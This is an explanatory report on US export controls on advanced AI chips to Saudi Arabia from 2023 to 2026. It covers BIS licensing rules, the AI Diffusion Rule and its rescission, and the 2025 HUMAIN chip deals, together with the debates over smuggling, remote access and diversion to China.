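# US export controls on advanced AI chips for Saudi Arabia, 2023 to 2026

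## How Saudi Arabia came under US chip controls, 2023 to 2024

Since October 2023, companies have needed a license from the US government to ship the most advanced American AI chips to Saudi Arabia. Washington introduced the controls mainly because it feared that China would obtain the chips through third countries or use them there remotely. The license requirement covered Saudi Arabia because the kingdom was on an older list of countries that raise concerns about missile technology. The policy has changed several times since. The Biden administration issued a worldwide scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025. The Trump administration withdrew it and, in November 2025, approved sales to HUMAIN, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund.

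### Chips and licenses

An advanced AI chip multiplies and adds large arrays of numbers extremely fast by doing many calculations at once. Developers need this speed both to train an AI model on data and to run the finished model for users. The 2023 rules centered on the H100, a chip made by the Californian company Nvidia. Nvidia advertises that the H100 trains a large language model up to four times as fast as its predecessor, the A100. The number of chips a developer has matters as much as the speed of each one. Nvidia's *Form 10-K* (2025), its annual report to US securities regulators, describes systems in which tens of thousands of servers work together as one computer. A government that wants to limit who can build the largest AI models therefore has to watch both the type of chip and the number that any one buyer collects.

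The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, monitors these exports. It writes the export rules for goods with both civilian and military uses and decides on export licenses. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State also help review applications, according to GAO (2025), the audit office of the US Congress.

An export license covers only the goods, uses and parties that the exporter described in the application. BIS can attach conditions to the license or revoke it without notice. A false statement in the application voids the license from the day of issue.

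*Part 750* of the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) export regulations, as it stood in March 2026, sets the timetable for handling applications. Within nine days of registering a complete application, BIS approves it, announces that it intends to deny it, returns it, or refers it to the other departments. Each department then has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. If a department doesn't respond in that time, BIS treats it as having no objection.

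If the departments disagree, the chair of an interagency Operating Committee decides the case within 14 days. A department that objects has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which votes within 11 days. The next appeal, to the Export Administration Review Board, must also be filed within five days, and the board has 11 days to decide. A department that loses there has five days to take the matter to the president. Together with the earlier stages of review, these periods add up to 90 days, the legal limit for resolving an application or sending it to the president.

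The 90-day license review can take much longer in practice because several steps don't count toward the limit. These include requests for more information or negotiations over conditions, if the applicant has agreed to them; checks on the foreign recipient before licensing; requests for assurances from the recipient's government; and some consultations with other governments. A large sale of AI chips to a state-backed buyer could plausibly involve all of these.

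The licensing system was reasonably quick for ordinary business. BIS handled nearly 38,000 applications in fiscal 2023, took 38 days on average and approved 85 percent, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. These figures are a poor guide to AI chips because they cover all controlled goods.

### How BIS measures a chip

BIS sorts chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which it defined in the October 2023 rule. The formula is:

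TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and the formula includes the 2 because manufacturers count this as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their values, and if it can work at several bit lengths, the exporter uses the highest result.

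For the H100, in the version called SXM, Nvidia lists 3,958 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. That figure assumes "sparsity", a technique that saves work by skipping zeros in the data, whereas BIS counts performance without it. Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* page, from a German university computing service, gives the conversion: without sparsity the speed is half, or 1,979 trillion. Nvidia's number already counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so MacTOPS is half of that again, 989.5, and the sum is:

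2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832

At 16 bits the chip runs half as fast on numbers twice as long, and the result is the same.

The rule's main threshold is a TPP of 4,800, and an H100 has more than three times that. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) added a second test to stop buyers from getting the same computing power by combining many smaller chips. Under this test, a chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also falls into the strictest category if its "performance density", meaning TPP divided by the relevant area of silicon in square millimeters, is at least 5.92. At a TPP of 1,600, that means an area of about 270 square millimeters or less.

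### The notice of summer 2023

The United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The first sign of similar controls for the Middle East came in Nvidia's quarterly filing of August 28, 2023. The company disclosed that the government had informed it of a new license requirement for some A100 and H100 products, covering certain customers and "other regions, including some countries in the Middle East", as quoted in Fox Business' *Biden administration restricting Nvidia’s sales of AI chips*. Nvidia had received the notice in the quarter that ended on July 30, at least four weeks before the filing.

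Nvidia did not name the countries or, as the business news outlet AGBI pointed out, give a reason. It had said of the 2022 restrictions that officials wanted to keep chips from military users in China. In a separate statement quoted by the South China Morning Post, Nvidia said that the new requirement did not affect "a meaningful portion" of its revenue. Countries other than the United States, China and Taiwan accounted for about 13.9 percent of its $13.5 billion in quarterly sales, or some $1.9 billion. Nvidia did not disclose the Middle East's share of that amount.

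Nvidia first named Saudi Arabia in connection with the public rule that followed in October. Its 2025 annual report described the summer notice in the same words as this filing, again without naming a country. Nvidia's disclosures therefore do not support dating the Saudi controls from the filing.

### The October 2023 rule

BIS released that rule on October 17, 2023. The 2022 controls on advanced AI chips had covered China and Macau. The new rule extended them to three existing country groups in US export regulations: D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology concerns) and D:5 (countries under a US arms embargo, including China). BIS exempted any country that was also in group A:5 or A:6, which include most US allies and close partners.

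The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) shows that Saudi Arabia was in country groups D:3 and D:4 as of January 1, 2024. The D:4 listing brought it under the chip rule. D:3, which covers chemical and biological weapons concerns, played no part in that rule. Saudi Arabia was in none of the A groups, so nothing exempted it.

| Country | D groups | In A:5 or A:6? | Treatment of the most powerful data center chips |
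|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | D:3, D:4 | No | License needed, presumption of approval |
| Vietnam | D:1, D:3 | No | License needed, presumption of approval |
| Israel | D:2, D:3, D:4 | Yes (A:6) | No license needed on these grounds |
| China | D:1, D:3, D:4, D:5 | No | License needed, presumption of denial |

Israel was also in D:4, and the controls excluded it only because it was in A:6 as well. On the day of the release, Nvidia (2023) described the covered countries to investors as including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam "but excluding Israel". The products it listed ranged from the A100 and H100 to the RTX 4090, along with any system that contained them.

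BIS said the controls were meant to prevent diversion, the movement of exported chips to a user or use that the United States has not authorized. It wanted to close routes through third countries, "particularly those with AI commercial and research ties to the PRC". It cited public reporting that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and had used data centers outside China that contained such chips. The second practice, a form of remote access, was harder to regulate because no chip crosses a border when a customer rents computing time. BIS mostly asked for advice on remote access, inviting cloud companies to comment on possible further rules, including a duty to identify their customers.

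The groups fit this purpose only loosely. Countries are in D:4 because of concerns about missiles, so membership is weak evidence of a country's dealings with Chinese AI companies. Malaysia was in no D group, so a Malaysian-owned company could still import H100s without a license under this rule, while a Saudi company could not. Using the existing groups did, however, let BIS cover most of the Gulf at once.

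Because the H100 is made in Taiwan, BIS also widened its "foreign direct product" rule for the same countries. The rule extends US jurisdiction to certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology, so a shipment from Asia to Riyadh could need a US license even if it never entered the United States.

Most importantly for Saudi buyers, BIS promised to review applications for countries outside D:5, other than Macau, under a presumption of approval, meaning that it would normally grant the license unless it had a specific reason to refuse. The presumption became one of denial if the recipient or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS would thus normally approve a license for a Saudi-owned data center company in Riyadh but refuse one for a Chinese company's subsidiary there.

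The exception depended on a company's headquarters and ownership, so it did not cover a Saudi company that worked with Chinese researchers, took Chinese investment short of control, or rented computing power to Chinese customers, even though BIS had cited such ties as part of its reason for the rule. Officials worried about these ties had to address them case by case, by refusing an application despite the presumption of approval or by adding conditions to the license.

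BIS created a license exception for a second tier of less powerful data center chips, and for chips above 4,800 that their makers neither designed nor marketed for data centers. Exporters to China had to notify BIS before using the exception, but exporters to Saudi Arabia could use it without notice if they had a written purchase order and the goods were not for a military use or user.

The rule was to take effect on November 17, 2023, but on October 23 the government told Nvidia that the requirement applied immediately to the A100, H100 and three related products. A month later, Nvidia warned that sales to China and the other affected destinations, which had brought in about a quarter of its data center revenue, would "decline significantly" that quarter, as Fortune (2023) reported. It expected growth elsewhere to more than make up for the loss.

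### Licensing in practice

The presumption of approval made licenses likely to be granted, but in 2024 delays and license conditions became the real constraint. In its report for the year to January 26, 2025, Nvidia told investors that licensing had been "time-consuming" for countries in groups D:1 and D:4, which the rule had used to cover Saudi Arabia and Vietnam. It called the license conditions onerous, even for small systems that could not train the most advanced models, and complained that the government made decisions in a closed process without clear standards. It also said that some conditions limited foreign firms' ability to build large clusters of chips and rent them out as a service. Such limits would have directly affected any Saudi plan to become a regional supplier of computing power, and they were also the most direct tool that officials had against remote access.

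Nvidia is not a neutral source, since every delayed license delays a sale. Its account also covers two whole groups of countries, so it does not show how any Saudi application fared. But Nvidia said it had received no licenses to sell the restricted products to China, while for the D:1 and D:4 countries it objected to the wait and the terms. This implies that BIS was granting licenses for countries in those groups, which is consistent with the presumption.

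Official data that could settle the matter is scarce. US law generally requires BIS to keep information about license applications confidential unless the agency finds that releasing it is in the national interest, and the latest annual report that Transport Topics could cite in a 2026 article covered fiscal 2023. Meanwhile, the range of affected products grew to include Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell, which needed licenses for the same countries from the start.

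In autumn 2024 BIS opened a second route, under which a data center abroad could get approval in advance. BIS based it on its existing Validated End-User program, in which it vets a recipient once and then lists the goods the recipient may receive and where, so that suppliers need no separate license for each shipment. An operator that planned to buy chips in many batches could go through one thorough review instead of several slow ones. A few months later, BIS built on the same idea in the AI Diffusion Rule and added limits on quantity.

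## Saudi Arabia under the AI Diffusion Rule, and the rule's withdrawal

In January 2025, during the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited how much computing power each country, including Saudi Arabia, could import in advanced AI chips under ordinary licenses. Under the October 2023 rule, a Saudi buyer needed a license but faced no fixed limit on quantity. The new rule would have let approved data center operators go well beyond the limit if they accepted strict security duties. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but on May 13 BIS announced that it would not enforce it.

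### Three groups of countries

BIS required a license worldwide for the most powerful chips and divided countries into three groups, commonly called tiers. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the text, lists 18 allies and partners in the most favored group, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. Companies based there could import chips without a license after signing a one-time certification. BIS would normally refuse licenses for Macau and for countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Every other country, including Saudi Arabia, fell into a middle group.

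The change was smaller for Saudi Arabia than for some other countries in this group because Saudi buyers already needed licenses. Neither Israel, which BIS had exempted in 2023, nor Malaysia was among the 18 partners.

The rule also treated a company according to where its ultimate parent was headquartered. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* gave the example of Volvo, which would have counted as Chinese because the Chinese carmaker Geely owns most of it. For the same reason, a Saudi company could not have avoided the limits by building its data center in France.

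### What a Saudi buyer could have obtained

BIS set the limits in total processing performance (TPP). An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so dividing a limit by that figure gives the number of H100s it would have allowed. The same limit would have allowed fewer chips if they were faster.

| Route | Limit in TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per recipient per year | 26.9 million | 1,699 |
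| Ordinary licenses, whole country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | about 49,900 |
| The same, with the maximum increase for government assurances | 1.58 billion | about 99,800 |
| One approved national operator, end of 2025 | 1.5825 billion | about 100,000 |
| One approved national operator, 2027 | 5.064 billion | about 319,900 |

**Small orders.** BIS created a license exception for recipients that took no more than 26.9 million TPP in a calendar year:

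26,900,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 1,699 H100s

The rule defined the recipient as the ultimate parent that owned the chips, so companies under one Saudi parent would have shared a single allowance. But it is doubtful that they could have used it. The section creating the exception ruled out only Macau and arms-embargoed countries, but another section in AGORA's copy of the rule restricts D:4 countries, which included Saudi Arabia, to a short list of license exceptions that omits this one. The omission may have been a drafting mistake, but read literally, the rule required a license for even a small Saudi order.

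**Ordinary licenses.** BIS would normally approve licenses for a middle-group country until they reached a combined 790 million TPP for the years 2025 to 2027, and would then refuse further applications:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

The allowance was a running total for the whole period and did not include chips imported before 2025. BIS could raise it by up to 100 percent for a country whose government gave the United States assurances. Buyers would have competed for the allowance but could not easily have reserved a share for later. Each application needed a purchase order or equivalent contract, and licenses would generally have lasted one year instead of the usual four.

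**National operators.** A company from a middle-group country could apply to become a "national validated end user", a version of the advance approval from autumn 2024 that covered its data centers in one country. Each company had its own limit, which started at 633 million TPP in the first quarter of 2025 and rose in steps:

- First quarter of 2025: 633,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 40,000 H100s
- Fourth quarter of 2025: 1,582,500,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 100,000
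- Fourth quarter of 2026: 4,272,750,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 269,900
- 2027: 5,064,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 319,900

BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* says that these chips did not count toward the country's limit of 790 million TPP. By 2027, a single approved Saudi company could therefore have held more than six times as much computing power as all the kingdom's ordinary license holders together.

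Approval would have been much harder to get than an ordinary license. The rule called for an arrangement between the Saudi and US governments, and BIS could withdraw an operator's status if either side ended it. The operator had to:

- have no ties to military or military-intelligence users, as US export rules define them;
- remove Chinese-made advanced chips and networking equipment from its supply chain;
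- report Chinese shareholders and joint ventures;
- send BIS an inventory and a customer list twice a year;
- show that it could verify that the chips had not left the country, for example by timing signals to nearby servers.

The data centers had to meet FedRAMP High, a demanding US government standard for cloud security, and an outside assessor had to certify their compliance every year. BIS prohibited windows in the server areas. It also told operators not to give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the Chinese government or military.

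Operators also needed BIS's permission to train the most advanced closed models (those with unpublished parameters) in middle-group countries or for customers based there. Without permission, they could still adapt such a model using up to 25 percent of the computing used for its original training, and run finished models for customers. A Saudi operator could have built a large business serving AI models under these terms.

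**Universal operators.** Companies based in the United States or the 18 partner countries could seek a single approval covering most of the world. Saudi companies were not eligible, but an American cloud company could have used this route to build in Saudi Arabia. It could place up to 7 percent of its total AI computing power in any one middle-group country and 25 percent in all of them together. US companies also had to keep at least half of theirs at home. For a company with computing power equal to one million H100s, the Saudi limit would have been:

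1,000,000 × 15,832 = 15.832 billion TPP in total

7% of 15.832 billion = 1.108 billion TPP

1.108 billion ÷ 15,832 ≈ 70,000 H100s

### The argument over the limits

In the rule's preamble, partly reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS cited US intelligence assessments that the most advanced AI models could support military operations and cyberattacks, help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, and assist mass surveillance. BIS also expected large benefits from trusted organizations using AI under secure conditions. It therefore limited large clusters of chips but allowed more chips for operators that accepted its security terms. It also argued that a three-year plan would make the controls predictable for industry.

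Technology companies and some allied governments objected that the rule would hurt American competitiveness and innovation, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*. TechTarget's *Trump targets AI diffusion rule as big tech talks AI race* reported that Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, called global sales by US companies a critical measure of success in AI.

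Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, defended parts of the rule in a July 2025 letter. They warned that foreign subsidies were drawing American AI infrastructure abroad and that the United States could give up control of technology with military uses. They wanted to keep the limits on moving computing power overseas and the security requirements for foreign data centers, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senators Call for Keeping Certain Parts of AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

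The two sides disagreed about what would preserve the American lead. This matters for countries like Saudi Arabia because a chip sold there brings revenue to an American company but also adds to computing power outside the United States. The rule would have addressed one of Nvidia's complaints about licensing, the lack of clear standards, by publishing the quantities in advance, but it would not necessarily have made approvals faster.

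Partner governments had a diplomatic grievance, which the Trump administration took up in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), saying that the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Under the rule, however, governments could earn a higher limit through assurances, and their companies could become national operators. The complaint is more convincing for countries that had previously bought chips freely than for Saudi Arabia, which was already under license controls, though the kingdom would have faced a numerical limit for the first time.

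A third objection was that the rule would help China. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS (Harithas 2025), accepted that the United States needed to stop diversion to China but argued that the limits would push middle-group countries toward openly available AI models. China was the largest contributor of these models and could become the leader of a rival set of technologies. The usual reply was that the rule would affect few countries, since most AI data centers were in the United States and the favored group. Harithas answered that this "grossly understates" the effect on countries with large plans, including Saudi Arabia.

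For Saudi Arabia, much depended on whether BIS would approve a Saudi national operator. With approval, the kingdom could have imported hundreds of thousands of chips. Otherwise, ordinary licenses would have allowed at most about 50,000 H100s over three years, or twice that with assurances. A Saudi government unsure of approval would have had good reason to keep Chinese suppliers available.

### Withdrawal without a replacement

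On May 13, 2025, while President Trump was visiting the Gulf, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who heads BIS, told enforcement officials not to apply it. BIS promised to publish a formal rescission and, later, a replacement. The Commerce Department had called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and said its successor would be "much simpler", according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

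Saudi purchases still required licenses after the announcement. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls*, the informal rescission left the earlier regulations in place, and those had required licenses for Saudi Arabia since 2023. The kingdom avoided the new quantity limits but lost the prospect of a national operator with a large published allowance. BIS went back to deciding license applications case by case.

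The legal position was confusing because the worldwide license requirement, which had replaced BIS's 2023 wording for the most powerful chips in January 2025, remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is 'Incredibly Unclear,' Industry Officials Say* (2025) reported that in June one consultant was not yet comfortable telling clients to ignore the requirement. Exporters to Saudi Arabia had less reason to worry than most, because they needed a license under either version. However, Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Still 'Discussing' Replacement for AI Diffusion, Seeing Lengthy Licensing Times* (2025) reported that a BIS official, also in June, acknowledged that license applications were taking longer than usual.

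BIS came close to publishing the replacement once. It sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, but withdrew it on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). An official agenda had described the plan as rescinding parts of the AI Diffusion Rule and creating "a more streamlined framework".

In the meantime, Warren asked GAO whether BIS could suspend the rule by press release. In a May 12 decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), GAO found that the non-enforcement policy was a rule, which BIS had to submit to Congress before it could take effect. Commerce argued that it had only told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. GAO disagreed because the policy covered every company and effectively canceled their duties under a regulation still legally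 in force.

BIS did not resume enforcement. Pillsbury, a law firm, advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the AI Diffusion Rule because the government has five years to pursue violations. The risk was greatest for unlicensed sales to countries that only that rule had covered.

On May 31, 2026, BIS also clarified the limits of its suspension, reminding exporters that they still needed a license to supply companies with Chinese headquarters or parents, wherever those companies operated. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, BIS had first imposed that requirement in 2023 and had suspended only certain new obligations from 2025.

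Kessler told Congress on July 14, 2026 that the administration no longer intended to replace the AI Diffusion Rule and would work on other rules instead, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). Three days later, Warren wrote to him that this left a gap, because a separate rule meant to stop chip factories from supplying Chinese front companies depended on the worldwide license requirement that BIS was not enforcing (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

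BIS formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, eighteen months after announcing the rescission, in a rule that also introduced controls on remote access. The new rule kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule and a license exception for chip manufacturing, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also restored the earlier license requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, so Saudi buyers still needed a license, once again because the kingdom is in D:4.

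## The May 2025 deals, the fear of diversion to China, and HUMAIN's promises on Huawei

On May 13, 2025, the day BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, American technology companies announced deals with HUMAIN during President Trump's state visit to Riyadh. The Public Investment Fund launched HUMAIN that month to run data centers, sell cloud computing and develop Arabic AI models. The companies described plans for hundreds of thousands of advanced AI chips but still needed export licenses to ship them. Members of Congress and outside analysts objected that China could benefit. HUMAIN later promised US officials that it would not buy equipment from the Chinese company Huawei.

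### Plans, orders and licenses

The central deal was with Nvidia (2025). HUMAIN planned data centers with up to 500 megawatts of capacity and "several hundred thousand" Nvidia chips over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300s. The Middle East Institute, a Washington research organization, estimates that 1,000 megawatts can power roughly 500,000 such chips. At that rate, the full plan would include about 250,000 chips, and the first phase would supply about 7 percent of them.

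| US company | What it announced with HUMAIN | How firm it was |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Up to 500 megawatts over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300s | No price given |
| AMD | 500 megawatts over five years, in data centers from Saudi Arabia to the United States | Joint investment of "up to" $10 billion |
| Amazon Web Services | An "AI Zone" in Saudi Arabia with servers, cloud services and training | Joint "plans to invest" more than $5 billion |
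| Qualcomm | Cooperation on processors and AI chips | Non-binding memorandum |

HUMAIN was not the only Saudi buyer. In a separate statement that day, Nvidia (2025) said that it would deploy up to 5,000 Blackwell chips with the Saudi Data and AI Authority, a government body, and that Aramco Digital, part of the state oil group, would build AI computing infrastructure.

It is unclear how much of this HUMAIN had ordered. *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, described the 18,000 chips as an order. In their statement, the companies described them only as the first phase of deployment. Nvidia (2025) listed HUMAIN as a partnership in its May 28 quarterly results and gave no order value.

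The licenses were separate from the deals themselves. AMD (2025) listed export rules and licensing requirements among the risks to its plan, while Nvidia's statement on HUMAIN did not mention licenses. According to Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025), BIS issued guidance that same week under which any such deal needed the Commerce Department's approval. The department did not announce an authorization for HUMAIN until November.

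By 2026 HUMAIN was running several facilities with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm technology, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle*. Its firm plans remained much smaller than the May 2025 figures. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) reported that in October 2026 HUMAIN and Nvidia announced a program of about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts, to begin in the last quarter of the year.

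### Smuggling

Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, objected on the day of the announcements, warning that China could obtain chips sent to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmaker Criticizes Possible Chip Exports to UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2025). Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, complained that there was "no clarity" on how the two countries would prevent this, Fox News reported. Republicans were more cautious. John Moolenaar, the House committee's chairman, asked for "verifiable guardrails" on any AI deal, but he was specifically concerned about the Emirati company G42, according to The Hill's *Trump walks ‘geopolitical tightrope’ in AI race*.

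Smugglers can order chips through a middleman with false paperwork, or remove them from a data center after they are installed. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, thought both unlikely. He told an investment forum in Riyadh that the spread of American chips was "not a risk with a friend like Saudi Arabia at all", as Maccioni, Saba and colleagues reported for Reuters. His main practical argument, quoted in *Trump's AI czar downplays risk AI chip exports could be smuggled* (Alper, 2025), was that the chips come in server racks eight feet tall and weighing two tons, and "they don't walk out doors". Sacks also said that an inspector could simply visit a data center and count the racks.

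The arithmetic is on his side. Nvidia's largest systems hold 72 of these chips each, so HUMAIN's first phase would fill:

18,000 ÷ 72 = 250 racks

One person could count those in a day, but a count would show only that the cabinets are there. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two others with diverting servers to China through Taiwan and Southeast Asia. The accused allegedly faked documents and used dummy equipment to pass audits, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, which valued the scheme at $2.5 billion. Patel and colleagues note that anyone with physical access can also fake the result of software that reports a chip's location. They recommend unannounced inspections. Inspectors would also have to identify individual machines to catch dummies.

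Even so, HUMAIN is a poor fit for known smuggling methods. Fortune (2025) reported a case in which the accused allegedly shipped chips from Alabama to China through Malaysia and Thailand. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. These networks depend on buyers who can disappear. HUMAIN is a state-owned company with large, fixed sites, and it will need US licenses for years. In *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) point out that AI chips need replacing after three to five years, and they consider the threat of refusing future licenses Washington's strongest means of enforcement. Large-scale smuggling by HUMAIN would put its whole business at risk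 for a one-time gain. The loss of a few racks, or of a smaller shipment to another Saudi buyer, is easier to imagine.

There is no publicly known case of advanced AI chips reaching China through Saudi Arabia. This is not strong evidence of safety, because HUMAIN's first large data centers opened only in 2026 and there were few chips to divert before then. The harshest assessment of the kingdom came from William Reinsch, a trade specialist and former official, who wrote in CSIS's *Export Controls* that people in export enforcement regard both Saudi Arabia and the UAE as "notorious sieves" from which American technology tends to reach Russia or China. He gave no examples, and his remark concerned technology in general.

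Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, went further than the evidence allowed when he said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", as Fortune reported. A month later, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a paper from CNAS, a Washington security research institute, concluded that smuggling to China had probably been large enough to undermine US controls significantly. The prosecutions since then support that view, though they involve countries other than Saudi Arabia.

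### Remote access by Chinese companies

A Chinese company can rent chips abroad, train a model on them, and bring the model home without smuggling anything. The OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad* (2025) describes Chinese engineers who carried hard drives of training data to Malaysia and rented servers with Nvidia chips there.

Seven Democrats, including Krishnamoorthi and Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, raised this problem on May 16. In a joint statement from Warner's office, *Warner, Coons, Shaheen, Reed, Kelly, Himes, Krishnamoorthi on Trump’s Middle East AI* (2025), they said that Congress had worked to keep the best chips from China and from anyone "who would grant remote access to China". They saw no credible security assurances in the deals.

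This objection applies to HUMAIN much more directly than smuggling does, because renting out computing power is part of its business, and counting racks would not show who was using them. HUMAIN and Nvidia said the data centers would serve industries "across Saudi Arabia and worldwide". HUMAIN's chief executive, Tareq Amin, called the AMD project "an open invitation to the world's innovators".

The usual remedy is to require the operator to check the identities of its customers, at least those renting large amounts of computing power. Patel and colleagues, who supported the deals, recommended such checks but warned that buyers can hide their identities by ordering through other companies. They cite Huawei, which obtained most of the silicon for its Ascend AI chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through orders placed by another company, Sophgo.

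Analysts also disagree about which Chinese customers to exclude. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy would stop them from training advanced AI models and from any military or intelligence use, but would let them rent chips for other purposes. They think the United States benefits when Chinese companies depend on foreign cloud services. Stricter critics would exclude all Chinese customers, which is simpler to enforce because an operator can check a customer's nationality more easily than what it uses the chips for. Neither approach was in place in May 2025. Axios reported that it was unclear whether the deals restricted access at all, and BIS did not introduce general controls on remote access until November 2026.

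### Staff, Chinese equipment and stolen models

China could also gain from a Saudi data center by stealing the AI models that run there. A trained model consists of numbers called weights, which can cost billions of dollars to produce but fit into a few terabytes of storage. An employee could copy them, or a hacker could get in through compromised network equipment.

In a May 19 letter to the secretaries of commerce and state, eight Senate Democrats (2025), including Schumer and Elizabeth Warren, wrote that Saudi Arabia and the UAE had partnered with Huawei, held joint exercises with China's military and built relationships with Chinese military universities. They feared that the Chinese military could gain access to the two countries' AI infrastructure and train models there.

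Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy proposed that large buyers remove technology made by Huawei and other blacklisted suppliers, end Chinese ownership links and follow US cybersecurity guidance. Patel and colleagues added background checks on staff, storage that customers' software cannot access, and limits on how fast data can leave a data center, which would make copying a model slower and easier to notice. They had Emirati data centers in mind, but the same measures would work in Saudi ones.

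Model theft would matter little at a HUMAIN data center that ran only openly available models, but a great deal at one that held an American laboratory's best unpublished model. As HUMAIN's owner, the Saudi government can vet staff and guard the buildings, but US officials have less authority over a Saudi operator than over an American one. For this reason, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy preferred that the largest shipments go to subsidiaries of American companies or to joint ventures with them.

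### Moving computing power out of the United States

Some critics had objections that did not depend on China gaining access to the chips. Chips sent to Saudi Arabia are not available to American buyers, and the host country controls the land, the electricity supply and physical access to the machines. The eight senators warned that Nvidia's Blackwell chips were already sold out until the end of 2025 and that American startups would wait longer. The seven Democrats feared that the United States could come to depend on the Middle East for AI as it once had for oil.

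Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to the research organization RAND, told Axios that Gulf subsidies could draw data centers abroad, as foreign subsidies had drawn semiconductor and solar manufacturing. He expected American companies to remain the main users of the chips, but asked how much control they would have over machines "thousands of miles away in the desert". The weight of the racks would also make them hard to bring home in a crisis.

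Patel and colleagues replied that the deals would give American companies more computing power overall. US data centers were running short of electricity, the Gulf had plenty, and Gulf money would also pay for construction in America. The Saudi developer DataVolt, for example, had promised to invest $20 billion in US data centers. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy caution that such totals often include projects that were already under way.

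The strength of the objection depends on quantity. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy considered tens of thousands of chips over two to three years manageable, including HUMAIN's first 18,000. They became concerned above about 400,000 H100-equivalents within two years, enough to put a country on course for data centers comparable to the largest in the world. They count a GB200, the GB300's predecessor, as 2.5 H100s. Using the same ratio:

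- First phase: 18,000 × 2.5 = 45,000 H100s
- Full plan, at about 250,000 chips: 250,000 × 2.5 = 625,000 H100s

The first phase would have fitted just within the AI Diffusion Rule's limit for ordinary licenses, about 49,900 H100s. At the time, the largest AI data center, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, reportedly had around 200,000 chips. The full plan would exceed 400,000, but over five years, and the largest American sites would also have grown by then. The senators' letter referred to "millions" of chips for the two Gulf countries together, far more than the companies had announced for Saudi Arabia.

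### Would Huawei have taken the market?

More broadly, the administration argued that refusing to sell would leave the market to China. Sacks said in June 2025 that restrictions on the Gulf would push its governments "into the arms of China". If Huawei's chips were everywhere in five years, he added, "that means we lost". Reinsch compared this with the 1990s debate over encryption exports, when industry argued that countries would buy the technology anyway, so it was better that they buy it from America. He agreed with the policy but thought Sacks was applying it to the wrong countries.

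The seven Democrats called the claim about China false, saying China made fewer and worse chips than the deals offered. Patel and colleagues supported the deals but agreed that Huawei did not have the capacity to sell its Ascend chips outside China. The White House itself put Chinese chips one to two years behind American ones. Huawei therefore could not have filled HUMAIN's order in 2025.

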